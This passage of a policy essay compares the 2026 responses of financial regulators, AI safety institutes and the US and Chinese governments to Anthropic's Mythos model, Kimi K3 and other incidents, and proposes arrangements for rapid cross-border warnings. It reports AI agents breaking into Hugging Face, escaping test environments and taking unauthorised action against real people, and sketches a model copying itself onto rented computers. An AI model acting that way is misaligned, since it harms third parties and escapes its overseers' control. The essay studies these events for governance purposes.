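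These were all national meetings. The international discussion began the following week, when finance ministers, central bankers and regulators came to Washington for the spring meetings of the IMF and the World Bank. They had expected to talk about the war in the Middle East, private credit and government debt, but Mythos dominated the meetings, according to the Irish Times article *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*.

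Representatives of the FSB's members discussed the Mythos model on 15 April. The FSB was by then collecting members' information about it to share with all of them (Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos*). Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, who runs the FSB's main committee on risks, said there was no immediate attack or crisis.

The finance officials were partly lucky with the timing. The IMF and the World Bank hold these meetings twice a year, so a disclosure on a random day has about a one in eighteen chance of coming in the ten days before one. The FSB's plenary, its main decision-making body, had last met in November 2025 and did not meet again until 1 June. Without the spring meetings, officials could still have telephoned each other or called a special session, but they would have had to decide that Mythos justified doing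 so.

The security expert Bruce Schneier called the Mythos episode "very much a PR play by Anthropic, and it worked". He pointed out that a security firm had found some of the same flaws with older, cheaper models, though he accepted that turning a flaw into a working attack is harder than finding it. Officials who couldn't test Mythos had no good way to tell whether he or Anthropic was right.

The Bank of England's group met on 22 April. It includes the chief executives of Britain's eight largest banks, and officials from the Treasury, the financial regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre. Afterwards it said the industry was "prepared", according to Bloomberg Law's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). On 15 May the Bank, the regulator and the Treasury jointly warned that the leading models could already hack better, faster and more cheaply than a skilled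 human. The two statements don't strictly conflict, since a bank can be prepared for a serious danger, but it's hard to see how the group could have been confident in April, when few British firms can have tried Mythos on their own systems.

### Waiting for access

Most European regulators had not been able to test Mythos by the spring meetings. François-Louis Michaud, the new head of the European Banking Authority, described its response as "a process that is starting". Christine Lagarde, the president of the ECB, said she didn't think any governance framework existed for such models.

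The FSB's plan to pool information could provide only limited help. If one country's officials have tested a model and officials in twenty others have only read about it in the newspapers, the twenty can learn only what the first country is willing to tell them.

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, also chairs the FSB. He asked Anthropic to explain the model's abilities to the FSB's members, and in May the company agreed, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Retail Banker International. It also agreed to give high-level briefings to some other institutions outside the United States, including the European Commission. But Anthropic had agreed to a White House request not to give the model itself to more organisations.

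In mid-April, Anthropic planned to offer Mythos to British financial institutions the following week. In May, *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, still put the number of organisations with access at about 40, mostly in the United States.

The FSB's members took roughly a month to get from their first discussion to the promise of a briefing. That is slower than arranging a swap line, but the Federal Reserve can lend its own dollars, whereas a private company owned Mythos and the White House had a say in who else could use it.

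China's membership gave the FSB one advantage over the AI institutes' network. If Anthropic briefed the whole membership, Chinese officials would hear about an American model's abilities through a body that both countries already belonged to.

After the plenary on 1 June, the FSB (2026) said that powerful AI models might sharply increase cyber risks and that firms could make things worse by repairing their software in a hurry. Members also welcomed a report on how financial firms should adopt AI, which they planned to publish for comment within weeks and deliver to the G20 in October. The US government had requested it as G20 president, so it was not a response to Mythos.

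In late August Bailey wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors before their meetings on 31 August and 1 September. According to the summary in FSB (2026), he warned that advanced AI could change the speed, scale and cost of cyberattacks enough to damage confidence across the financial system. He asked authorities to support "safe and responsible model release", but the FSB had no power to require it.

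The letter came more than four months after the disclosure. That delay mattered because Anthropic's restrictions could only hold off wider access temporarily. In July the UK institute estimated that the best open-weight models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. By that estimate, a model with hacking abilities like Mythos's might become available for anyone to download between early August and early November, a period that had already begun when Bailey's letter reached the G20.

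### What the AI institutes did

The UK institute was the first AI institute to publish anything about Mythos. It found the model roughly as good as its rivals at individual hacking tasks but better at combining many steps into a complete break-in. According to The Next Web, Mythos was also the first model to carry out a simulated attack from start to finish.

The institute published its findings online, so officials in Paris or Tokyo could read them as soon as anyone in Washington could. This gave foreign governments some evidence that did not come from Anthropic, but a French bank couldn't learn from it which flaws Mythos would find in the bank's own software.

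Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said on 28 April that many countries wanted to learn from the UK institute's work. She planned to cooperate more closely with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In the next two months Britain announced an agreement with Australia's institute and a joint statement with Germany, which doesn't belong to the institutes' network. The UK institute described both as general cooperation on testing and safety, not as responses to Mythos.

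The institutes' fastest joint work came in July. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July and planned to let anyone download it by the 27th. The AI Security Institute had intended to test the model once it could be downloaded. Instead, it and the US centre tested the online version and published a joint assessment on 23 July, seven days after the online release and before the download release.

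They gave Kimi K3 two main tests, according to NIST:

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks | Never gained full control of the target | Never gained full control | Gained full control in 20 of 41 cases on average |
| Attack a simulated company network in 32 steps | Reached step 17 on average | Reached step 11 | Reached step 28.5 |

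Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of its ten attempts. That result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 44%, so it doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed. The average number of steps is better evidence that the model was weaker than its American rivals. The simulated network also had no defenders. The institutes could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

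The single success still mattered because in April only a restricted model could complete a simulated attack of this kind. About fourteen weeks later, a model that anyone would soon be able to download had done it too. The testers also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting attacks.

Seven days is fast for two agencies in different countries. Their close ties probably helped, and they didn't need Moonshot's permission because the service was already available. But they couldn't make Moonshot delay the download, so the assessment could only warn people.

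It was also the work of only two of the network's members. All the members met in Seoul that month, but they had planned the meeting since at least April. UK AISI's posts up to late October include no joint test, warning or statement from the whole network about Mythos, Kimi K3 or the Hugging Face break-in. Britain coordinates the network, so it would probably have announced one. The members may have exchanged information privately, but there is no public evidence that they acted together.

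### Two presidents and an incident line

President Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May, according to Fudan University. Afterwards China announced that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI, but gave no date. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, published the following week by CSIS, a Washington think tank, noted that the United States had not issued a similar statement.

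Little public progress followed over the next two months. On 21 July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the talks would be held before President Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September. Bessent would lead for the United States, but the two sides had not settled the date, place, agenda or other participants. According to Quartz (2026), one of Reuters' sources said China would need about a month of internal consultation to choose which ministries to send. China wanted the talks to be technical rather than political.

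The Americans also had reason to want technical experts there. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) advised both governments to pair senior officials with technical experts, partly because a 2024 meeting in Geneva had stalled. They also suggested concentrating on dangers that both countries faced and leaving out subjects such as export controls.

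By early September, the US was reportedly planning to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China. The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* linked the plan to two cases over the summer in which AI agents had broken out of their test environments.

On 20 September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, as Sedensky (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Bessent*. They left out chip export controls. On 21 September Beijing had not said whether it accepted, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Trump and Xi then met in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) recounts that the White House announced the channel on 25 September and the Chinese government confirmed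 it the next day.

The announcement came 133 days after Trump left Beijing. The public dates divide that time as follows:

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the end of the Beijing visit to the report that Bessent would lead the talks | 67 |
| From that report to the American proposal | 61 |
| From the proposal to the announcement | 5 |

Private discussions may have started before 20 September, so the last stage could have taken longer than it appears. But the two governments seem to have spent most of the summer deciding who should talk and about what. Once they had a narrow proposal and a summit that week, they agreed within days.

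Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China would use the channel to alert each other to serious incidents, and that he also expected them to compare ways of testing models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

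Earlier hotlines between the United States and China have not worked well. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* notes that calls on their defence telephone link need 48 hours' notice. Nobody in Beijing answered the hotline in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, or in 2001, after an American military aircraft collided with a Chinese one near Hainan. An AI channel could fail in the same way if either government refused to answer in protest.

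Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI, but did not say what they were. In its account, the Chinese government promised more cooperation on AI, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), although the United States had tightened its chip controls days earlier. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

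The governments had also promised another round of the AI dialogue by the end of November. It's unclear whether the Shenzhen meeting counted as that round. Five days after the meeting, the business publication Caixin still described the next round as due that month (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026).

In September, more than 30 countries also called for stronger controls on AI. But the call was not binding, and the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, opposed global regulation that could constrain AI. Trump stated this position to leaders from around the Pacific in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

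### The Hugging Face break-in

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Unlike the Mythos case, this was an actual attack on another company. The news emerged in the same week as the assessment of Kimi K3.

Hugging Face responded first. According to The Decoder, its staff used open-weight models to help fight off the agents, which took considerable effort. The first detailed outside account came in August from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, which found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

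Public authorities took longer. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, about seventeen weeks after the news, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, according to Reuters.

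The Commission could not have used its new powers over AI developers in July, because they took effect only on 2 August. Even then, it took about ten weeks to start asking questions, and another seven passed before the press learned of a planned investigation. Some lawyers also think the AI Act's exemption for research covers this kind of testing. The Commission would need to settle that before it could fine anyone, and a company would probably challenge a hasty decision in court.

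The UK institute's most relevant work came on 28 September, when it reported that a newer OpenAI model attempted unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. By then it had also published an account of an incident in its own testing, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October it published a study of why the model involved had done this. This openness may help other institutes avoid the same mistake, but it could also make companies more careful about giving the institute their unreleased models.

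### The dates side by side

In this table, action means a measure that goes beyond talking, testing or publishing.

| Who responded, and to what | Contact | Announcement | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Treasury and Federal Reserve, Mythos | Week of 6 April | None found | Banks had begun testing Mythos on their systems by 13 April |
| Bank of Canada, Mythos | 10 April | None found | None found |
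| UK finance authorities, Mythos | 22 April | 15 May, joint warning | None found |
| FSB, Mythos | 15 April | 1 June, then Bailey's letter in late August | None, though Anthropic agreed in May to brief members |
| UK institute, Mythos | By 20 April | By 20 April, test results | None |
| UK and US institutes, Kimi K3 | 16–23 July | 23 July, joint assessment | None |
| Institutes' network, all three events | July, scheduled meeting | None on these events | None found |
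| US and Chinese leaders, AI incidents | 13–15 May | 25–26 September | No public opening date for the channel |
| More than 30 governments, AI in general | Not known | September, call for controls | None found |
| European Commission, escaped agents | By mid-October, questions to companies | 4 December, press report of a plan | Investigations possible from December |
| California, Hugging Face | Not known | 16 November | Lawsuit filed the same day |

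Specialised officials reached the contact stage first, and the two institutes published joint findings much faster than the two presidents did. But the table contains no case of several countries acting together within days. The only early entry in the last column is American banks testing a model that an American company had given them.

The rows also cover different tasks. Calling in a country's own banks needs no foreign agreement, and the banks can hardly refuse. Moonshot could not prevent others from testing Kimi K3. Using an incident line between the United States and China requires a government to admit to its main rival that one of its own companies has lost control of something. The presidents were also working towards a series of summits on trade and security rather than reacting to Mythos.

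Bessent's record is the closest thing to a fair comparison. He helped bring the heads of America's largest banks together within days, and he also led the American side of talks with China that took more than four months to produce an incident line. He was a political appointee both times, so that can't explain the difference in speed. He had the authority to call the banks to a meeting, and they shared his interest in avoiding attacks, whereas the talks with China required the consent of a government that was also trying to win a technological race against his own.

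## What would let AI safety institutes act within days

Since at least January 2024, people have proposed financial regulation as a model for cooperation on AI. Most have borrowed its slow part, the writing of common rules. Financial officials also have powers and contracts they can use at once. AI safety institutes could create some of these themselves, but for the rest they would need consent from companies or new powers from governments.

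### From the Basel Committee to Chatham House

Pablo Hernández de Cos, then governor of the Bank of Spain and chair of the Basel Committee, called the coordination among financial authorities "really remarkable" in a newspaper interview and suggested that people working on AI could learn from it (Prakash, 2024, *AI’s impact and lack of coordinated regulation*). That April, he asked financiers in Washington whether they were ready to cooperate on AI in their own industry (Hernández de Cos, 2024, *Managing AI in banking*). But his committee has usually taken years to reach agreements, so it is a poor model for an emergency.

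Later proposals also borrowed from financial regulation. After 2008, governments agreed on extra rules for banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system, and left most other banking rules to each country. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) proposes the same approach for AI, with a narrow treaty that would apply only to the most powerful systems and cover loss of control and the use of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. The institutes' network would help develop shared tests and a common format for reporting incidents. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), written with Costa Rica's technology minister, points to a network in which financial regulators from different countries jointly test new products. These may be good ideas, but the obligations and experiments they involve take years to set up.

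In a March 2026 paper for Chatham House, Wilkinson and colleagues propose that governments give the institutes formal roles in a crisis, place their staff near political leaders and fund them properly. Governments would also define trigger conditions in advance. Once an event met those conditions, officials could demand data from companies, temporarily restrict an AI system's operation and open channels to other countries. Technical experts from several countries would help work out what had gone wrong, much as WHO's teams do in an outbreak. Wilkinson and colleagues think the institutes' network is most likely to host these teams eventually, but suggest starting with allies who already share intelligence.

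The paper has better evidence on how crises lead to new rules than on how officials act in the first week. In one of its examples, the United States and others had drafted an agreement to phase down a group of refrigerant gases years before governments adopted it in 2016. The draft saved time on the wording, but governments still took years to support it.

Wilkinson and colleagues also list four conditions that made the response to the 2008 crisis succeed: the harm fell on all the major powers, the institutions already existed, the facts were clear, and a few people had the authority to act. A warning that AI was automating AI research would probably not meet at least two of these conditions. The country with the leading company might see an advantage instead of a harm, and experts would argue about the facts.

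### Planning for a crisis, and the case for looser networks

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) examines what governments would need to do in an AI crisis. It gives the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented computers. This raises the questions of who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and what legal powers that agency would need to stop the model.

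One study listed 65 abilities a government might need in an AI crisis and rated 13 of them against a range of scenarios. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the study's methods for setting priorities. But when the study counted only abilities that could stop the crisis with acceptable side effects, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, and containing a model already in use qualified in 32%. In some loss-of-control scenarios, a government needed 12 of the 13 abilities, with no substitute for any of them.

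The team assigned the ratings itself, with at most two per ability, and calls the numbers illustrative. Still, the pattern is plausible. The institutes can't contain anything, but they can coordinate, which helps in almost every crisis though it rarely ends one.

In his earlier paper, Mengesha proposed a registry in which companies, cloud providers and agencies would file plans for specified scenarios. Each plan would state what triggers action, what the filer will then do, and what resources it will commit. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act. He cites experiments in which players had to pool enough money to prevent a disaster. When they didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed because each player expected the others to hold back. This is a good argument for agreeing on a threshold in advance, even a slightly arbitrary one.

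Plans of this kind are also fairly cheap. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and researchers to rank ways of improving AI security. Playbooks for responding to incidents came third for cost-effectiveness, and sharing information about threats and incidents came second for importance. (Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, so RAND asked its reviewers to look for bias.)

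Some people would rather keep the network loose. In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) takes internet security as his model. After a computer worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, organisations and countries set up their own response teams, and in 1990 a forum called FIRST began to connect them. He wants institutes to develop expertise at home and make their tests comparable. MacCarthy and Schonander want any global forum on AI risks to stay "rigidly non-regulatory". They would start with the United States and China exchanging methods, and perhaps promising to call each other between meetings if something urgent happened.

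A loose network is easier to join because nobody has to give up any power. But WannaCry exposed a weakness: response teams could warn people but couldn't make them install an update. The Federal Reserve's swap network also had no central body running it, but it worked quickly because each agreement was specific and each party had something to commit. If the institutes had something to commit, they could copy that design without creating a global overseer.

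### What each cause of speed would cost to copy

Each of the four explanations for central bankers' speed has an equivalent for AI.

| Central banks have | Institutes would need | Main costs | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular private meetings | A meeting of institute heads every two months, and an official on call at all hours | Senior staff time, secure phones, security clearances | Institute heads, ministers and security agencies |
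| Shared norms | A common test for research automation, with agreed warning levels | Computing time and months of argument | Technical staff for the test, ministers for levels that lead to action |
| Delegated authority | Power to demand data within a day and order a short pause | Lawsuits, and companies volunteering less | Parliaments, or Congress in the United States |
| Standing arrangements | Signed agreements between pairs of institutes, rehearsed twice a year | Legal work and staff time | Ministers, and companies whose secrets are involved |

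The meetings are the easiest part. If ten institute heads each spend three days on each of six meetings a year, they use 180 working days in total. Company representatives should stay away from at least some sessions so that the heads can admit what they don't know. The officials on call may matter even more, since an emergency will probably happen between meetings.

A shared test is harder to agree on because people can measure "most of the research" in different ways. Suppose a company's AI completes 80 research tasks a week that would each take a person one hour, and its staff complete 20 that take ten hours each. The AI does 80% of the tasks but only 29% of the work measured in human hours (80 ÷ 280). An institute that counts tasks could raise the alarm while one that counts hours sees nothing unusual, even though both have calculated correctly.

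Risk thresholds are still unsettled. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the OECD's account of a workshop it held with the UK institute, notes that the terms involved have no universally accepted definitions. The Red Lines campaign asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must not cross, and they are about to miss that deadline. The institutes don't need to wait for them. They could agree on a low threshold for alerting each other, since a phone call commits them to little, and leave ministers to set the higher threshold at which governments act.

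Delegated authority is the hardest to arrange, because only legislatures can grant it and each would have to pass its own law. It could also damage the institutes' current work. Companies show them unreleased models voluntarily, and might show them less if the same officials could order a pause. An easier option would leave the order to a minister but require an answer within 24 hours of an institute's request. The minister would stay responsible, and officials wouldn't lose a week working out who should decide.

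UN talks could build wider support for such powers, but not quickly. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in July 2026 and will next meet in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Finishing it by late 2027 would be fast for the UN.

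Ten institutes would need 45 agreements to connect every pair (10 × 9 ÷ 2), but only nine if each of the others signed one with Britain, which already coordinates the network. The Federal Reserve was a similar hub for the swap lines. Each agreement should include specific terms for warnings, which are missing from the published descriptions of Britain's existing agreements. Britain would also need the companies it tests to let it pass on warnings, or it might have to withhold them despite the agreements.

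### What an institute has to offer

In 2008 the Federal Reserve could create the dollars that foreign banks needed. In an AI emergency, foreign governments would need information about a model, access to it, or a change in how a company uses it. An AI safety institute can produce some of that information, but the company owns the model and usually the computers that run it.

| The institute can do this itself | It needs the company's consent | It needs a government order |
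|---|---|---|
| Test a public model with other institutes and publish a joint finding | Give another institute access to an unreleased model | Make a company hand over a model or its records |
| Formally ask a company to delay a release | Pass on results from an unreleased model | Block a release |
| Warn its own ministers | Place observers inside the company | Limit how a company uses its own model |

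A formal request has no legal force, but companies might still comply. A company that refused three governments' experts would have to defend that decision if something later went wrong. Many companies would also want to stay on good terms with their regulators and customers.

If the danger is automated research, the institutes should ask the company to limit the computing power it gives to AI-run research for a short time, and to let observers in. Delaying the model's release would not stop the research, because the company could keep using the model on its own computers. A delay might even speed up the research by freeing computers that would otherwise have served customers.

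Governments can act quickly when they already have the legal power. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government used export controls to restrict foreign access to Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew the public model altogether. The government has since lifted the controls on Fable 5, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, but as of mid-July it still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

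That was as fast as the central banks acted after Lehman failed, but it was one government acting alone, and it cut off America's allies along with everyone else. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) pointed out that Europe gets its strongest AI hacking tools from a private company, under a licence that a foreign government grants and can revoke. An export order also doesn't restrict what a company does with its model at home.

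### A warning in hours: an illustration

The company, agreements and times in this example are all invented.

Suppose an American company's AI begins to do more than half of the company's AI research, measured in human hours, and the UK institute has voluntary access to the company's models. The best joint response would be for the British, American and Canadian institutes to ask the company to cap the computing power it gives to AI-run research for fourteen days while they check its safeguards.

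Suppose first that nobody has prepared. The company has no duty to tell anyone, so the UK institute finds out thirty days later, when it tests the model before release. Its lawyers need three days to decide whether it may tell Washington and Ottawa. The three institutes then spend ten days repeating tests and arguing about what counts as most of the research. Their governments take another two weeks to approve a joint request, largely because none of them knows who should sign it. The company agrees and applies the cap three days later.

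Now suppose that the institutes and the company signed agreements a year earlier. The company has promised to report within three days of crossing the agreed level, and reports at the last moment. The official on call in London reaches Washington and Ottawa within two hours, because the company has already consented to a short warning. The American staff repeat the agreed test, and all three institutes accept the result after 36 hours. The heads of the institutes may make the request themselves unless a minister objects within twelve hours, and none does. The company rehearsed the cap in the spring and applies it in ten hours.

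| Part of the response | Without agreements | With agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 720 hours | 72 hours |
| Contact | 72 hours | 2 hours |
| Agreement | 240 hours | 36 hours |
| Authorisation | 336 hours | 12 hours |
| Execution | 72 hours | 10 hours |
| Total | 1,440 hours (60 days) | 132 hours (5.5 days) |

If automated research made progress five times as fast, the company would achieve in those 60 days what used to take it 300, and in 5.5 days what used to take about four weeks.

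The institutes can't cut the total response time to days by themselves. Even if they made all their own preparations, the response would take 780 hours, or more than a month, if the company told them nothing until the test before release. The institutes need companies to have a duty to report, or at least to make a firm promise to do so. Companies have moved some way towards this. *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November governments and leading AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. But a company might not consider unusually good research progress an incident.

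The example also assumes the company agrees. If it refused, only the US government could impose the cap. That might add a day or two if a suitable law and a 24-hour deadline for the minister were already in place. If Congress had to pass the law first, it would probably take longer than the thirteen days it needed for the 2008 bank rescue. The present administration may also prefer to leave the matter to companies. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes the agreement that top executives signed with President Trump in September as mainly about self-regulation.

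### Objections and replies

China doesn't belong to the network, so a cap on an American company might just help Chinese companies catch up. But the company would lose little of its lead in fourteen days, and the network could do a lot without China as long as most of the leading companies are American. The United States would probably refuse a pause of several months, though, unless China paused too.

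Chinese experts seem to recognise many of the same problems. Researchers from Renmin University and Cambridge led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a largely Chinese report on how ready 24 countries were. It found that fewer than 30% of them had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and that there were clear gaps in cross-border information sharing and exercises. It recommends setting thresholds in advance. However, the report doesn't represent the Chinese government's position. Chinese officials would also have trouble checking an American warning. For example, Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos.

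Secrecy is a problem even between allies, because a company's rivals would want to know how it automated its research. The institutes could send each other only a warning level and the name of the test, and withhold the method and the model's details. That would protect most of the secret, but so few companies are at the frontier that officials could often guess which one had triggered the warning. The company would have to accept that risk when it signed its testing agreement.

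False alarms could ruin the arrangement more quickly. Mengesha warns that they make a system lose credibility and create pressure to relax its standards. If 20 of every 1,000 tested models really cross the level, a test that catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the rest will flag 18 models correctly and 49 wrongly. A single warning is then right only 27% of the time. If a second institute tests the flagged models and makes its errors independently, a double warning is right about 87% of the time.

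This suggests that one institute's result should lead to a phone call, and only a joint finding should lead to a request. Two institutes that run the same test will tend to make the same mistake, so they should agree on what to measure but use different tasks and staff. A false alarm would do limited damage if the cap expired automatically after two weeks.

Critics may also worry about accountability, since unelected officials would be interfering in work worth billions of dollars. Wilkinson and colleagues would subject emergency powers to scrutiny, limits set by the courts and strict transparency. The law could list the permitted actions, make each one expire automatically and require the government to publish every use within about a month. Similar rules should cover formal requests, because a company may feel unable to refuse an agency that influences its future. These rules would not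 fully satisfy critics, who would learn of a decision only after it had taken effect. But governments will intervene in a real emergency anyway, and a legislature has more control over powers it has debated in advance.

Rivalry among the members is harder to overcome. The original signatories of the September call for stronger controls on AI came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They asked for shared reporting of serious incidents, and for countries to explore an institution that could convene them when an AI system crosses a threshold. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists these signatories, who included leaders from five of the network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore. The United States and Britain, which have the best access to unreleased models, were not on the list.

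Separate agreements help here, because a reluctant member can't stop the others from signing. Stauffacher also argues that most countries will accept limits on AI only if they get better access to it in return, so offering access might win over members without a leading company. Neither idea makes up for a lack of American cooperation. If the US government decided that a British warning threatened an American lead, the other nine members could publish what they knew and restrict the company's products at home, but they couldn't make the company change its research.

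Central bankers built their trust over decades, but AI safety institutes have less time because AI changes within months. Mengesha notes that nuclear safety and other fields also learned to coordinate through long practice. The institutes can replace some of that practice with rehearsals. The British and American institutes took only seven days over Kimi K3 when they were less than three years old, and the swap lines worked in 2020 although almost all the governors of 2008 had left. Rapid change is a bigger threat to the agreements than to trust, because a test written in January may be too easy by June. The agreements should therefore refer to whatever test the technical staff currently endorse, so that the staff can replace it every few months without asking ministers to sign again.
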